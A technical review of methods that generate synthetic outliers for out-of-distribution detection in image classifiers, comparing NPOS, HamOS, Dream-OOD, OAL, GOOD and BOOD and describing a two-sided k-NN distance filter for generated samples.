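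The method can also make the classifier less accurate. In the ImageNet test by Li and Zhang, the network trained with NPOS classified 69.9% of ID pictures correctly, compared with 73.1% for CIDER and 76.3% for VOS. Tao and colleagues found almost no drop in accuracy when they fine-tuned CLIP, with 79.4% for NPOS and 79.6% for cross-entropy. Developers trying NPOS should therefore first train the same network with the compact loss alone, then add the outliers and keep them only if they improve detection on several kinds of OOD input without reducing accuracy.

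## Steering a generator towards sparse regions

NPOS draws about 1,000 noisy candidates around each boundary sample and keeps the one with the largest k-NN distance. This is practical because each candidate is only a random vector. Generating a picture takes hundreds of passes through a large network, so generating many and discarding most soon uses a lot of compute. The alternative is to steer the generator towards sparse regions while it makes each picture.

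Suppose a share $a$ of ordinary pictures falls in the wanted region. Rejection then takes $1/a$ pictures for each one kept. If steering makes each picture $g$ times slower, and a share $b$ of the steered pictures falls in the region, each kept picture costs as much as $g/b$ ordinary ones. Steering is therefore cheaper when

$$a < \frac{b}{g}$$

For example, if a steered picture takes 5.7 times as long to generate as an ordinary one and always qualifies, steering saves time only when fewer than 17.5% of ordinary pictures would qualify.

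Rejection also works with any score, including those without a gradient, which steering cannot use. The kept pictures follow the generator's own distribution within the region. Steering may raise the score without making the picture unusual in the intended way.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the methods below use diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in many small steps. During training, developers add noise to real pictures and the network learns to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats

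$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, t) + \Sigma_\theta^{1/2}(x_t, t)\, \xi$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is the network's estimate of a slightly cleaner picture, $\xi$ is fresh random noise and $\Sigma_\theta$ sets the size of that noise. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, runs these steps on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and decodes the last latent into pixels. The prompt enters as a series of vectors, called embeddings, which influence every step. A method can therefore steer the result by changing an embedding or by adding a small push at each step.

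### What rejection costs

Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, measured the cost of rejection on ImageNet. They fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class and used the negative log density as a "hardness" score, so their steering relies on something close to Mahalanobis distance and not on k-NN distance. The table gives the days that one A100 graphics processor needs to produce 5,000 pictures in each range of scores:

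| Hardness score | Ordinary sampling with rejection | Steered sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 200–240 | 1.99 days | 1.88 days |
| 240–280 | 5.74 days | 2.03 days |
| 280–320 | 16.79 days | 2.78 days |

Ordinary sampling took 8.4 times as long for the hardest range as for the easiest, so it must have generated about 8.4 times as many images. Steering saved almost no time in the easiest range but was six times faster in the hardest.

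Their sampler adds two pushes to each denoising step:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta + \Sigma_\theta^{1/2}\, \xi + \alpha\, \Sigma_\theta\, g_1 + \beta\, \Sigma_\theta\, g_2$$

The direction $g_1$ raises the hardness score, and $g_2$ makes a second network, trained to tell real pictures from generated ones, more likely to classify the picture as real. With a large $\alpha$ and without $g_2$, the sampler produced poor pictures, because broken pictures also have high hardness scores. Sehwag and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.5.

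The generator's own likelihood wasn't used for steering because it agreed poorly with neighbour distances. Models that calculate likelihood exactly have the same problem. One gave sketches a much higher likelihood than ordinary ImageNet photographs, although ImageNet contains few sketches.

#### Did the pictures reach sparse regions?

The sampler had raised the hardness score directly, so a high score would be weak evidence that the steering had worked. Sehwag and colleagues therefore generated 50,000 pictures and measured their average distance to the five nearest neighbours and their local outlier factor with 20 neighbours, based on features from a ResNet-50 that had not been used for steering. Both measures tended to be higher for steered pictures than for ordinary generated pictures or real validation pictures, and the difference from ordinary generated pictures was clearest for average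 neighbour distance. Two other networks gave the same result, so it was not just due to a weakness of one encoder.

The sampler could also have copied rare training pictures. The average distance from a steered picture to its nearest training picture was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for real validation pictures. A few copies could still exist despite the higher average, so Sehwag and colleagues also inspected the 500 closest pairs of generated and real pictures and found no identical pairs.

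For several generated images, the nearest real images belonged to a different class from the one the sampler was supposed to draw. Sehwag and colleagues treat these generated images as novel examples of the intended class and attribute the mismatch to the encoder placing them badly. Some of them may instead no longer show the class clearly, and neighbour distance can't show which explanation is right. This matters for the methods below, which also push towards sparse regions but label the results OOD, whereas Sehwag and colleagues wanted rare valid samples.

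### Following neighbour distance through feature space

Li and Zhang's method, HamOS (Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Outlier Synthesis), generates feature vectors instead of pictures, and it steers them by k-NN distance. For two classes $u$ and $v$, it scores a feature vector $z$ of length 1 by its average distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour in each class:

$$P(z) = \frac{\lVert z - z_{u(k)}\rVert + \lVert z - z_{v(k)}\rVert}{2}$$

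Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a sampling method that moves a point like a ball rolling over a landscape. The height of the landscape is the energy $U(z) = -\log P(z)$, so the ball tends to roll towards large neighbour distances, while random pushes keep it exploring. The sampler works as follows:

1. Choose a class and one of the classes nearest to it. Start at the midpoint between their centres, scaled to length 1.
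2. Give the point a random momentum $q$ along the surface of the sphere.
3. Adjust the momentum by half a step in the direction that lowers $U$, move the point along the sphere, and adjust the momentum by another half step. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
4. Compare the total energy $H = U(z) + \lVert q\rVert^2/2$ before and after the move. Accept the new position if $H$ has fallen. If it has risen by $\Delta$, accept with probability $e^{-\Delta}$, which is 82% for a rise of 0.2.
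5. Reject the new position anyway if the estimated ID density there is too far above the density at the starting midpoint.
6. Save the current position as an outlier and return to step 2 for the next round.

Step 5 is essential because $P$ is computed from only two classes. Suppose three tight classes lie at right angles to one another. The midpoint between the first two is 0.77 from each, so it scores 0.77. The centre of the third class is 1.41 from both, so it scores 1.41. Without step 5, the sampler would favour that centre for outliers, although it is full of ID data.

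The neighbour distance also steers the sampler fairly weakly. If the sampler ran for long enough, the density of its outliers would be proportional to $P$, so points with twice the distance would be only twice as common. On a sphere with many dimensions, almost every point is nearly at right angles to every class and has a score of about 1.41, so a long run would scatter outliers almost evenly over the sphere. Li and Zhang instead use short runs that start between classes, so the choice of starting point may matter as much as the distance.

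Two formulas printed in the HamOS paper are worth checking against the code before reproducing the method. The gradient of $U$ multiplies by $P$ where it should divide by $P$. The training loss for outliers is the average log probability over the classes, and minimising it pushes the network towards confident predictions on outliers, the opposite of what a detector needs. With two classes, for example, this loss is −0.69 if the network is undecided and −2.31 if it gives one class 99%.

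HamOS adds outliers to CIDER's contrastive loss, so CIDER is the most useful comparison. Compared with CIDER, HamOS lowered average FPR95 from 16.28% to 10.48% on CIFAR-10, from 49.64% to 46.68% on CIFAR-100 and from 46.31% to 44.59% on ImageNet. Some of the gain could come from the ordinary classification layer that HamOS trains alongside the contrastive loss. The 27.17% improvement that Li and Zhang report on CIFAR-10 is a relative reduction compared with NPOS, equal to 3.9 percentage points.

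On ImageNet, the choice of detection score mattered far more than the outliers. Li and Zhang normally score inputs by k-NN distance, but switching to SCALE on the HamOS network lowered FPR95 from 44.59% to 25.55%.

### Turning sparse embeddings into pictures

Dream-OOD generates outliers as pictures, so people can judge whether they are sensible, which they can't do by looking at feature vectors. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the work on Dream-OOD, presents being able to see the outliers as an advantage. The method first trains an encoder to align each picture's features with Stable Diffusion's embedding of its class name. It then samples new embeddings from regions where the in-distribution embeddings have low likelihood, replaces the class name in a prompt with each one, and generates a picture. *Dream the Impossible* (2023), the original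 paper, reports generating 100,000 pictures, 1,000 for each ImageNet-100 class.

With ImageNet-100 as the ID data, Dream-OOD had an average FPR95 of 38.76%, compared with 44.00% for NPOS. It did much better than NPOS on Places (39.87% vs. 59.66%) but much worse on Textures (53.99% vs. 8.98%). Plain k-NN distance on an ordinary classifier, which uses no synthetic images, averaged 41.38%, only 2.6 points behind Dream-OOD.

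*Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion* (Gao, He and Pu, 2024) proposes Outlier Aware Learning (OAL), a method that takes less computation and selects embeddings explicitly by k-NN distance. Like NPOS, it adds noise to the training features in the sparsest regions and keeps the results with the largest k-NN distances. The features come from a vision transformer. The selected vectors condition Stable Diffusion, and OAL trains on the resulting latents without using the finished images. It also averages each latent over all but one dimension, which discards most of its spatial detail.

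OAL uses only 300 such latents. A ResNet-18 learns to make its ID features independent of the outliers, and at the same time learns to imitate the transformer's outputs and features, a technique known as distillation. The results on CIFAR-100, using the energy score, separate the two effects:

| Training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.83% | 80.85% |
| Outliers only | 55.93% | 80.12% |
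| Distillation only | 51.45% | 83.50% |
| Both, mean of three runs | 51.30% | 83.36% |
| Both, best run | 47.00% | 84.91% |

Gao, He and Pu conclude that the outliers significantly improve detection, but only the best run supports this. The mean across runs is almost the same as with distillation alone, and the standard deviation is 4.14 points. Plain k-NN distance on the ordinary network was about as good, with an FPR95 of 52.35% and an AUROC of 83.67%.

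One possible reason is that OAL skips Dream-OOD's alignment step. It scales the transformer's features to the length of a class-name embedding but doesn't train them to point in a matching direction. Stable Diffusion learned to generate images from text embeddings, so the images it generates from these features may have little in common with the sparse-region training images the features came from.

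### Steering pictures by neighbour distance

*GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) steers the picture itself instead of an embedding. It can raise either the picture's k-NN distance, $D_k(x)$, or its energy score, $E(x)$, both computed with the same ordinary classifier. The distance is $D_k(x) = \lVert h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert - z_{(k)} \rVert$, where $h(x)$ is the classifier's feature vector for the picture and $z_{(k)}$ is its $k$-th nearest reference vector. The energy score depends on the classifier's logits and, like other energy scores, is not a true pixel density, although the paper describes it as measuring likelihood in pixel space.

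The classifier has learned from clean pictures, so it can't give reliable scores for the noisy ones that exist during generation. At each denoising step, GOOD therefore does the following:

1. It removes the predicted noise $\epsilon$ to estimate the finished picture, $\hat x_0 = (x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases.
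2. It passes $\hat x_0$ through the classifier and calculates $D_k$ or $E$.
3. It uses the gradient to find the changes to the picture that would raise this score.
4. It adds these changes to the next, slightly less noisy picture.

The prompt names an ID class, so the picture starts near that class and the pushes move it away. Weak pushes leave it looking like ID data, and strong ones make it too easy to recognise as an outlier, so Gao, Liu and colleagues use a range of strengths. They made 10,500 pictures with $D_k$ and 12,500 with $E$, then trained the classifier to separate them from ID pictures.

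The results on ImageNet-100 show how much each part contributed:

| Steering | Detection score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | Energy | 48.68% | 89.46% |
| k-NN distance | Energy | 32.93% | 91.98% |
| Energy | Energy | 32.23% | 92.29% |
| Both | Energy | 30.82% | 92.81% |
| Both | Energy and k-NN distance | 17.70% | 96.28% |

Energy steering and k-NN steering each give most of the benefit on their own. Adding k-NN steering to energy steering lowers FPR95 by only 1.4 points, while changing the detection score lowers it by another 13.1 points.

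#### A score that depends on the whole test set

The new score is $w D_k + (1-w)\hat E$, where $\hat E$ is the energy rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight is

$$w = 1 - e^{-a\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $a$ is a positive constant and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the k-NN distances in the test set differ from those of held-out ID pictures. The score of one picture therefore depends on the other pictures in the test set. When a test collection such as Textures has unusual k-NN distances, the score gives those distances more weight.

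A deployed detector would rarely have this advantage. Suppose $a = 1$ and a purely OOD collection has a divergence of 3, so $w = 0.95$. If only 1% of incoming pictures come from that collection and the rest are ID, the divergence and $w$ are both at most 0.03. The score would then consist almost entirely of energy, so the 30.82% obtained with energy alone is a better guide to GOOD's practical performance.

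Choosing the score separately for each test collection helps even without synthetic outliers. On the untreated ImageNet-100 classifier, k-NN distance was better than energy on iNaturalist and Textures but worse on SUN and Places. Using the better score for each collection gives an average FPR95 of 35.0%, compared with 48.68% for energy alone.

#### Unusual birds are still birds

According to Gao, Liu and colleagues, k-NN steering keeps images realistic but gives them rare features, such as birds in unfamiliar postures. They describe these images as useful, difficult outliers. But since the images still show birds, labelling them OOD teaches the detector to reject rare but valid samples.

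FPR95 would hardly reveal this mistake, because the 5% of ID pictures the detector rejects could include most of the rare ones. To check, a developer could collect unusual but valid pictures and count how many the detector rejects before and after outlier training.

### Pushing features across a decision boundary

Boundary samples lie at the sparse edge of the data, which is different from the decision boundary, where the classifier's predicted class changes in feature space. A ship photographed from above may have few neighbours yet be far from any other class. A dog that looks like a cat may lie close to the decision boundary between dogs and cats even though it has many neighbours.

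*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses distance to the decision boundary instead of k-NN distance. It starts with the same kind of encoder as Dream-OOD. It moves each training feature in small steps that make its correct class less likely, and counts the steps, up to 100, until the predicted class changes. It keeps the 5% of features that need the fewest steps, moves each one across the boundary and two steps further, and uses the results to condition Stable Diffusion.

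With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, BOOD lowered average FPR95 from Dream-OOD's 40.31% to 10.67% and raised AUROC from 90.15% to 97.42%. With ImageNet-100, FPR95 fell only from 38.76% to 35.37%, and BOOD did slightly worse than Dream-OOD on SUN.

The most informative results come from leaving out parts of the method. Liao and colleagues report these averages, in which the full method has its CIFAR-100 score:

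| Outliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Features near the boundary, not moved | 99.61% | 7.83% |
| Random features, moved across the boundary | 44.26% | 89.79% |
| Features near the boundary, moved across | 10.67% | 97.42% |

With an AUROC of 7.83%, the detector usually ranked ID pictures as more likely to be OOD than actual OOD pictures. Pictures made from unmoved training features presumably look like ordinary members of their classes, so training the network to treat them as OOD made it reject valid pictures.

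Choosing features near the boundary instead of at random lowered FPR95 by 33.6 points. This kind of comparison was missing for NPOS. The size of the effect is surprising, since both versions end up just across a decision boundary. Random features may have to move so far that Stable Diffusion no longer produces sensible pictures from them, but Liao and colleagues didn't test this. The table also gives no spread between runs.

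Crossing a decision boundary doesn't guarantee a good outlier. A feature that leaves the region for dogs may enter the region for cats, and Stable Diffusion may then generate an ordinary picture of a cat. Liao and colleagues found that continuing for more steps after the crossing could turn the pictures into another class.

### Comparing designs, costs and results

The five methods differ in what they generate, how many outliers they need and how clearly the experiments isolate the effect of the outliers:

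| Method | Outliers | Number | Reported cost | Effect on FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HamOS | Features between classes, steered by k-NN distance | A batch at every training step | Similar to VOS and NPOS | 49.64% with CIDER, 46.68% with HamOS |
| Dream-OOD | Pictures from low-likelihood embeddings | 100,000 | 16.7 or 26.8 hours | 48.68% without outliers, 38.76% with |
| OAL | Latents from embeddings with large k-NN distances | 300 | 9.2 hours | 51.45% with distillation, 51.30% with outliers added |
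| GOOD | Pictures steered by k-NN distance and energy | 23,000 | 5.7 times as long per picture | 32.23% with energy steering, 30.82% with k-NN steering added |
| BOOD | Pictures from embeddings across a decision boundary | 100,000 | 16.7 hours | 44.26% with random features, 10.67% with features near the boundary |

Two papers report different running times for Dream-OOD. Gao, He and Pu report 8.2 hours to train the encoder, 10.1 to generate the pictures and 8.5 to train the detector. Liao and colleagues report 0.61 hours for the encoder and 7.5 for the pictures. In their test, BOOD takes about as long as Dream-OOD, because selecting features takes minutes while generating pictures takes hours.

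GOOD needs fewer pictures than Dream-OOD, but its 23,000 steered pictures take as long to generate as about 131,000 ordinary ones. It saves time overall only if Dream-OOD's encoder is slow to train, and the time estimates conflict. If training the detector takes 8.5 hours for both methods, GOOD takes about 22 hours and Dream-OOD 27 by the longer estimates, or about 18 and 17 hours by the shorter ones.

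The next table gives the average FPR95 of each method. Figures with the same letter share a backbone and test collections:

| Method | CIFAR-100, no outliers | CIFAR-100, with outliers | ImageNet-100, no outliers | ImageNet-100, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | 80.19% (A) | 40.31% (A) | 48.68% (B) | 38.76% (B) |
| BOOD | 80.19% (A) | 10.67% (A) | 48.68% (B) | 35.37% (B) |
| GOOD, energy score | – | – | 48.68% (B) | 30.82% (B) |
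| GOOD, best published result | 48.31% (A) | 19.50% (A) | 48.68% (B) | 17.68% (B) |
| HamOS | 60.86% (C) | 46.68% (C) | – | – |
| OAL | 55.83% (D) | 51.30% (D) | – | – |

Groups A, B and C use a ResNet-34, and group D uses a ResNet-18. Group C tests on MNIST instead of the scene dataset iSUN, and group D includes the near-OOD datasets CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

Results that share a letter may still not be comparable. On CIFAR-100, GOOD's baseline without outliers is 48.31%, while the baseline in BOOD's comparison is 80.19% with the energy score. The baseline networks or the scores must have differed, so the gap between 19.50% and 10.67% is weak evidence of which method makes better outliers.

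Comparisons across papers are even weaker. The average FPR95 of NPOS on CIFAR-100 is 40.77% in its own paper, 46.68% in Liao and colleagues' comparison, 51.41% in Li and Zhang's, and 91.81% in Gao, He and Pu's. Gao, He and Pu used the energy score instead of NPOS's usual similarity to class prototypes, and the AUROC they reported for NPOS was close to chance.

### Sparse points or points near a decision boundary?

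On CIFAR-100, the evidence favours generating from points near a decision boundary. BOOD and Dream-OOD use the same backbone, generator and test collections, but BOOD's FPR95 is 29.64 points lower. BOOD also does better on all five OOD collections.

Some of the success of both methods could come from image resizing. Stable Diffusion makes large pictures, which have to be shrunk to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels, and a network may learn to recognise traces of the shrinking. That might help explain why both methods have an FPR95 of about 1% or less on iSUN, whose pictures also have to be shrunk. It wouldn't explain the difference between the methods, since Dream-OOD's outliers go through the same process.

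The results differ on ImageNet-100, where BOOD leads Dream-OOD by only 3.4 points and GOOD with k-NN steering alone has an FPR95 of 32.93%, 2.4 points better than BOOD. Both results come from Stable Diffusion outliers and energy-based scores. But GOOD also steers the picture directly and varies the steering strength, so its lead doesn't show that sparse points are better either.

No experiment described here changes only the selection rule. Dream-OOD and BOOD differ both in the starting points they choose and in how they move them. Dream-OOD samples from low-likelihood regions, while BOOD follows a gradient across a boundary. HamOS combines the two ideas by starting between classes and then steering by neighbour distance.

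BOOD's experiment compares starting from random features with starting from features near the decision boundary, using the same encoder, generator and rule for moving the features. Adding a third version that starts from the training features with the largest k-NN distances would directly test whether sparseness helps. Running all three on ImageNet-100 would show whether the large effect on CIFAR-100 carries over.

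Until someone runs that test, the case for selecting by k-NN distance is weaker than the case for selecting near a decision boundary, and even that case rests mainly on one paper and one dataset. The evidence that outliers must leave the ID data is stronger. BOOD's unmoved features made the detector worse than useless, and adding noise to ordinary ID features also harmed detection in the VOS experiments. A developer should therefore look through a sample of the generated images before training and estimate how many still show an ID class.

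## Filtering generated samples with a lower and an upper distance limit

A two-sided filter keeps the generated samples whose k-NN distance lies between a lower and an upper limit. It automates the first selection, which helps because a developer can look through a few hundred generated pictures but not 100,000.

The right limits depend on what the samples are for. Synthetic outliers should lie just outside the ID data, so that the classifier learns where its classes end. Rare valid samples should lie in the sparse part of the ID data and still belong to their class, so that the classifier gets more examples of unusual members. For example, a generated picture of a ship from above is useful as a rare valid sample labelled "ship", but using it as a synthetic outlier would train the detector to reject real ships.

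### What goes wrong at each end

Outliers from dense regions do the most harm, as the BOOD experiment with unmoved training features showed. Outliers from very distant regions do less harm, but they may be broken images or so easy that the network learns little from them.

Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023), in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection*, observed problems at both ends of the distance range. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that maps feature vectors to a space where they follow a standard Gaussian. Running it backwards turns random Gaussian vectors into new feature vectors, and the change-of-variables formula gives the density of each one. During training, Kumar and colleagues generated a batch of vectors this way and used the least likely one as a synthetic outlier.

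Detection first improved and then got worse as they increased the batch size. They explain that the least likely vector in a very large batch lies too far out for the network to learn from it where the ID data end. When they fixed the batch at 200 vectors and used more of them as outliers, detection also got worse, because some of the additional ones lay well inside the ID data.

The selection used the flow's likelihood, not k-NN distance, so the result supports an upper distance limit only by analogy. The explanation also depends on errors in the flow. If the flow matched the ID distribution perfectly, on average one in 201 real ID features would have a lower likelihood than the least likely of 200 generated vectors. With 1,000 vectors, the average would be one in 1,001. In both cases, the least likely vector would be as unusual as a very rare valid feature, but not remote. An imperfect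 flow can produce vectors much farther out, and a larger batch is more likely to contain one.

Kumar and colleagues also tried placing outliers at the edge of the data. They moved each group of vectors towards lower likelihood until the group's average likelihood matched that of the least likely ID feature. This did worse than choosing outliers from a batch, even at its best setting. They attribute the result to the outliers covering too little of the space outside the ID data, which suggests leaving some room between the lower and upper distance limits.

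The main danger for rare valid samples near the upper limit is a wrong label. In *Conformalised data synthesis*, Meister and Nguyen (2023) tested an upper limit on a small artificial dataset with two features and two overlapping classes. They laid an evenly spaced grid over the feature space and treated every grid point as a possible new example of each class. For each class, they summed the distances from the point to its five nearest training examples and compared the total with the totals for held-out examples. They added points below the limit to the training set, labelled with that class.

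The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of a class's members that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. Each figure is the mean of five runs:

| Upper limit, as a percentile of held-out examples | F1 score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic samples | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 90th | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 80th | 0.90 | 0.00 |
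| 50th | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 20th | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 10th | 0.72 | 0.18 |

With no limit, every grid point received both labels and the classifier could no longer separate the classes. A very strict limit left few samples to add, so the score fell back towards its value without synthetic data.

The drop between the 80th and the 90th percentile is concerning because rare valid samples lie roughly in that range. However, an evenly spaced grid exaggerates the problem because it samples sparse and dense regions equally densely, whereas a generator trained on the data would make relatively few samples in sparse regions. Grids also work only with very few features, because ten steps along each of 512 features would give $10^{512}$ points. Meister and Nguyen acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee against false labels.

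### The procedure

1. Choose an encoder, a value of $k$ and a reference set, and keep all three fixed.
2. Measure the k-NN distances of a held-out ID set.
3. Measure the distance of each generated sample in the same way, and convert it to a percentile, which is the share of held-out distances that are no larger.
4. Keep the samples that lie between the two limits.
5. Remove near-duplicates.
6. Inspect a random sample of what remains.

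The reference set must exclude generated samples, because they would otherwise count as one another's neighbours and make sparse regions look dense. Generated samples also need the same resizing and compression as the real pictures, since differences in processing can change the features.

*COMPASS* (Lahiry, Banday and colleagues, 2026), a system that recommends settings for supercomputer jobs, uses the percentile in step 3. It averages the distance from each generated configuration to its 20 nearest training examples and ranks the result among the averages for validation examples. It labels a configuration above the 99th percentile "unsupported" and any other above the 95th "caution".

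COMPASS has no lower limit, because a recommendation that closely resembles past jobs is fine. In a second check, five models predict the configuration's performance, and if their predictions differ more than they do on 95% of validation examples, COMPASS also labels the configuration "caution". Lahiry and colleagues added this check because a configuration can have many close neighbours and still get an unreliable prediction. A filter for rare valid samples similarly needs a second check, because an acceptable distance doesn't show that a sample's label is right.

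#### Distance to which class?

The two purposes need different reference sets. A rare valid ship should be at a suitable distance from other ships, so the developer should measure its distance to ships only and compare that distance with those of held-out ships. A synthetic outlier has to be far from every class, so the developer should measure its distance to the whole reference set.

VOS doesn't check whether an outlier drawn for one class is a likely member of another. When Kumar and colleagues discarded outliers that had a higher likelihood under another class's Gaussian, FPR95 fell from 48.22% to 45.59% with MS-COCO as the OOD data and from 52.74% to 47.96% with OpenImages, another large photo collection. Training took three times as long, because the method had to compute every outlier's likelihood under every class.

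Percentiles for individual classes require enough held-out examples. Karzanov and Detyniecki used class percentiles as a detection score on a dataset of ten dog breeds. All three versions they tried had an AUROC of 50% or less, although their main method, scored by energy, reached 99.55%. They suggest the held-out sets were too small. The dataset has 1,394 training pictures, about 139 per breed, and only some of those were held out. With 20 held-out distances, the 95th percentile depends almost entirely on the one or two largest.

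#### Copies and inspection

A filter on k-NN distance doesn't remove copies of rare training pictures, because a copy of a picture in a sparse region has almost the same k-NN distance as the original. The distance to the single nearest training picture reveals the copy, because it is close to zero. A developer can also measure this distance for held-out pictures, then discard generated pictures that are closer to a training picture than nearly all the held-out ones are. The developer also needs to compare the remaining pictures with one another, because a generator may produce the same unusual picture hundreds of times.

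For the final inspection, 100 randomly chosen samples that passed the filter are enough for a rough estimate of the share that are wrong. If none is wrong, the true share is probably below 3%. If ten are wrong, it is probably between 5% and 18%. The reviewer should count an intended outlier as wrong if it still shows an ID class, and an intended rare valid sample as wrong if it no longer shows its intended class.

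### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the 85th percentile of the held-out distances is 0.55 and the 95th is 0.61. The developer sets limits of 0.61 and 0.90 for outliers, and 0.55 and 0.61 for rare valid samples. Six generated pictures have the following distances:

| k-NN distance | Outlier filter | Rare-valid filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Too close | Too close |
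| 0.58 | Too close | Keep |
| 0.64 | Keep | Too far |
| 0.69 | Keep | Too far |
| 0.95 | Too far | Too far |
| 1.30 | Too far | Too far |

A filter that selected only for large distances, like the last step of NPOS, would have chosen the picture at 1.30. For vectors of length 1, that distance corresponds to an angle of 81 degrees. Unrelated directions are roughly at right angles, so this picture has almost nothing in common with the ID data in the encoder's representation.

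The pictures at 0.64 and 0.69 may not be outliers, because by definition 5% of valid ID pictures also have distances above 0.61. How many such ID pictures the filter keeps as outliers depends on the generator.

Suppose the generator makes 10,000 pictures, of which 9,000 still show an ID class and have the same spread of distances as the held-out set. About 450 of these 9,000 lie above the lower limit of 0.61. Suppose also that none lie above the upper limit of 0.90. If 600 of the other 1,000 pictures also fall between the limits, the filter keeps about 1,050 pictures, and about 43% of them are valid ID pictures that the detector would learn to reject.

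If the generator instead makes 5,000 true outliers, and 3,000 of them fall between the limits, only 250 of the 3,250 kept pictures, or about 8%, still belong to their original class. The filter therefore works much better when the generation method already moves most pictures out of their class. This is a second reason to steer the generator, besides avoiding having to discard most of what it makes.

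Raising the lower limit to the 99th percentile also helps. Only about 90 of the 9,000 valid pictures would pass. If 500 of the 600 outliers still passed, the share of valid pictures among those that pass would fall from 43% to 15%.

### Choosing the upper limit for outliers

ID percentiles suit the lower limit because they give the share of valid pictures that lie beyond it. They are much less useful for the upper limit. If the largest held-out distance in the example is 0.68, pictures at 0.69, 0.95 and 1.30 all get a percentile of 100. The held-out distances come only from valid pictures, so they can't show how far an outlier can be from the reference set and still be useful.

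A developer could still set the upper limit at a high ID percentile, as Karzanov and Detyniecki do with Mahalanobis distance. They use the 95th and 99th percentiles as their limits and recalculate them for each class at the start of each pass through the training data. They then use a binary search to find where a chosen direction from the class mean crosses the two limits, and place the outlier at a random point between the crossings.

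The outer limit seems to put these outliers in a range that also contains 4% of valid features, but the outliers differ from those features in direction. If a class has 128 features that follow a Gaussian, the 95th percentile of its Mahalanobis distance is about 12.5 standard deviations. An ordinary feature vector reaches that distance by deviating about 1.1 standard deviations in each of the 128 directions. An outlier that moves along a single direction deviates by all 12.5 in that direction, which practically no valid feature vector would do.

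A k-NN filter limits how far a sample can be from the reference data, but not in which direction. Generated samples between the 95th and 99th percentiles of valid pictures' k-NN distances are as far out as 4% of valid pictures, and the filter uses no other criterion to separate the two. An upper limit at the 99th percentile would therefore make the filter select mainly samples at distances typical of rare valid pictures.

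Across four datasets, Karzanov and Detyniecki's method had a mean AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 86.2% for VOS, 84.6% for training without outliers and 92.0% for NCIS, which makes outliers with a diffusion model. The methods use different outliers and training losses, so these results don't show how much the outer limit contributed. Karzanov and Detyniecki's method uses the same two default percentiles on every dataset, without tuning.

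There are several other ways to choose the upper limit:

| Basis for the limit | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| High ID percentile | Held-out ID pictures | Keeps outliers at distances where valid pictures also lie |
| Inspection at several distances | A few hundred human judgments | Measures how the pictures look, not whether they help training |
| Distances of real near-OOD pictures | A small validation collection | May suit only that kind of OOD input |
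| Training with several limits | Validation OOD pictures and many training runs | Expensive, and chance differences can decide the result |

A sensible first step is to inspect pictures at different distances. Suppose a developer looks at 50 pictures in each of three ranges and finds 4 broken ones between 0.61 and 0.75, 9 between 0.75 and 0.90, and 31 between 0.90 and 1.05. An upper limit of 0.90 would remove the range in which most pictures are broken. The developer can train with two or three limits around that value to check whether the exact value matters. The OOD pictures used for this choice must not appear in the final test.

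For rare valid samples, the upper limit can be a percentile of the ID distances, because these samples should lie where valid pictures lie. Setting it at the 95th percentile excludes the rarest 5% of valid pictures but reduces the number of wrong labels. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the generator fails in sparse regions, which can only be determined by inspecting the samples.

### Limits that adapt to local density

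A fixed upper limit, like a single detection threshold, doesn't allow for classes of different density. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) uses limits that vary with the local density. Each real picture's feature vector is the centre of a ball whose radius is the distance to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. A generated picture counts as realistic if its feature vector falls inside at least one ball.

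Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside balls drawn around real pictures. Recall is the share of real pictures that fall inside balls drawn around generated ones. High precision with low recall means that the generator makes good pictures but covers only part of the variety of real pictures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used $k = 3$ with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated pictures.

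The earlier circle example, with reference points every 5 degrees from 0 to 20, shows how the balls differ from plain k-NN distance. With $k = 2$, the balls around the two end points have a radius of 10 degrees, and the other three have a radius of 5 degrees. A generated point at 28 degrees is 8 degrees from the last reference point, so it falls inside that point's ball. A generated point at 35 degrees falls outside every ball.

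#### The rarity score

Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Rarity Score*, use the same balls to measure how unusual a generated picture is. The score is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the picture:

$$\text{rarity}(z) = \min_{i\,:\;\lVert z - z_i\rVert \le r_k(z_i)} r_k(z_i)$$

where $z_i$ are the feature vectors of the real pictures. A picture outside all the balls has no score, because Han and colleagues consider its quality too uncertain.

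| Generated point | k-NN distance | Rarity score |
|---|---|---|
| 12° | 0.052 | 0.087 |
| 28° | 0.226 | 0.174 |
| 35° | 0.347 | None |

Taking the smallest ball prevents a large one from making an ordinary picture look rare. The point at 12 degrees also lies inside the large ball around 20 degrees, but its score comes from the smaller balls nearby.

Selecting pictures with high rarity scores amounts to filtering for rare valid samples with a lower and an upper limit. The minimum score is the lower limit, and the edge of the balls is an upper limit that adapts to the local density. The point at 28 degrees would pass as a rare valid sample, but in the earlier NPOS example it was chosen as a synthetic outlier. Two published methods would thus give the same point opposite labels, and we can't tell from its distance which label is right.

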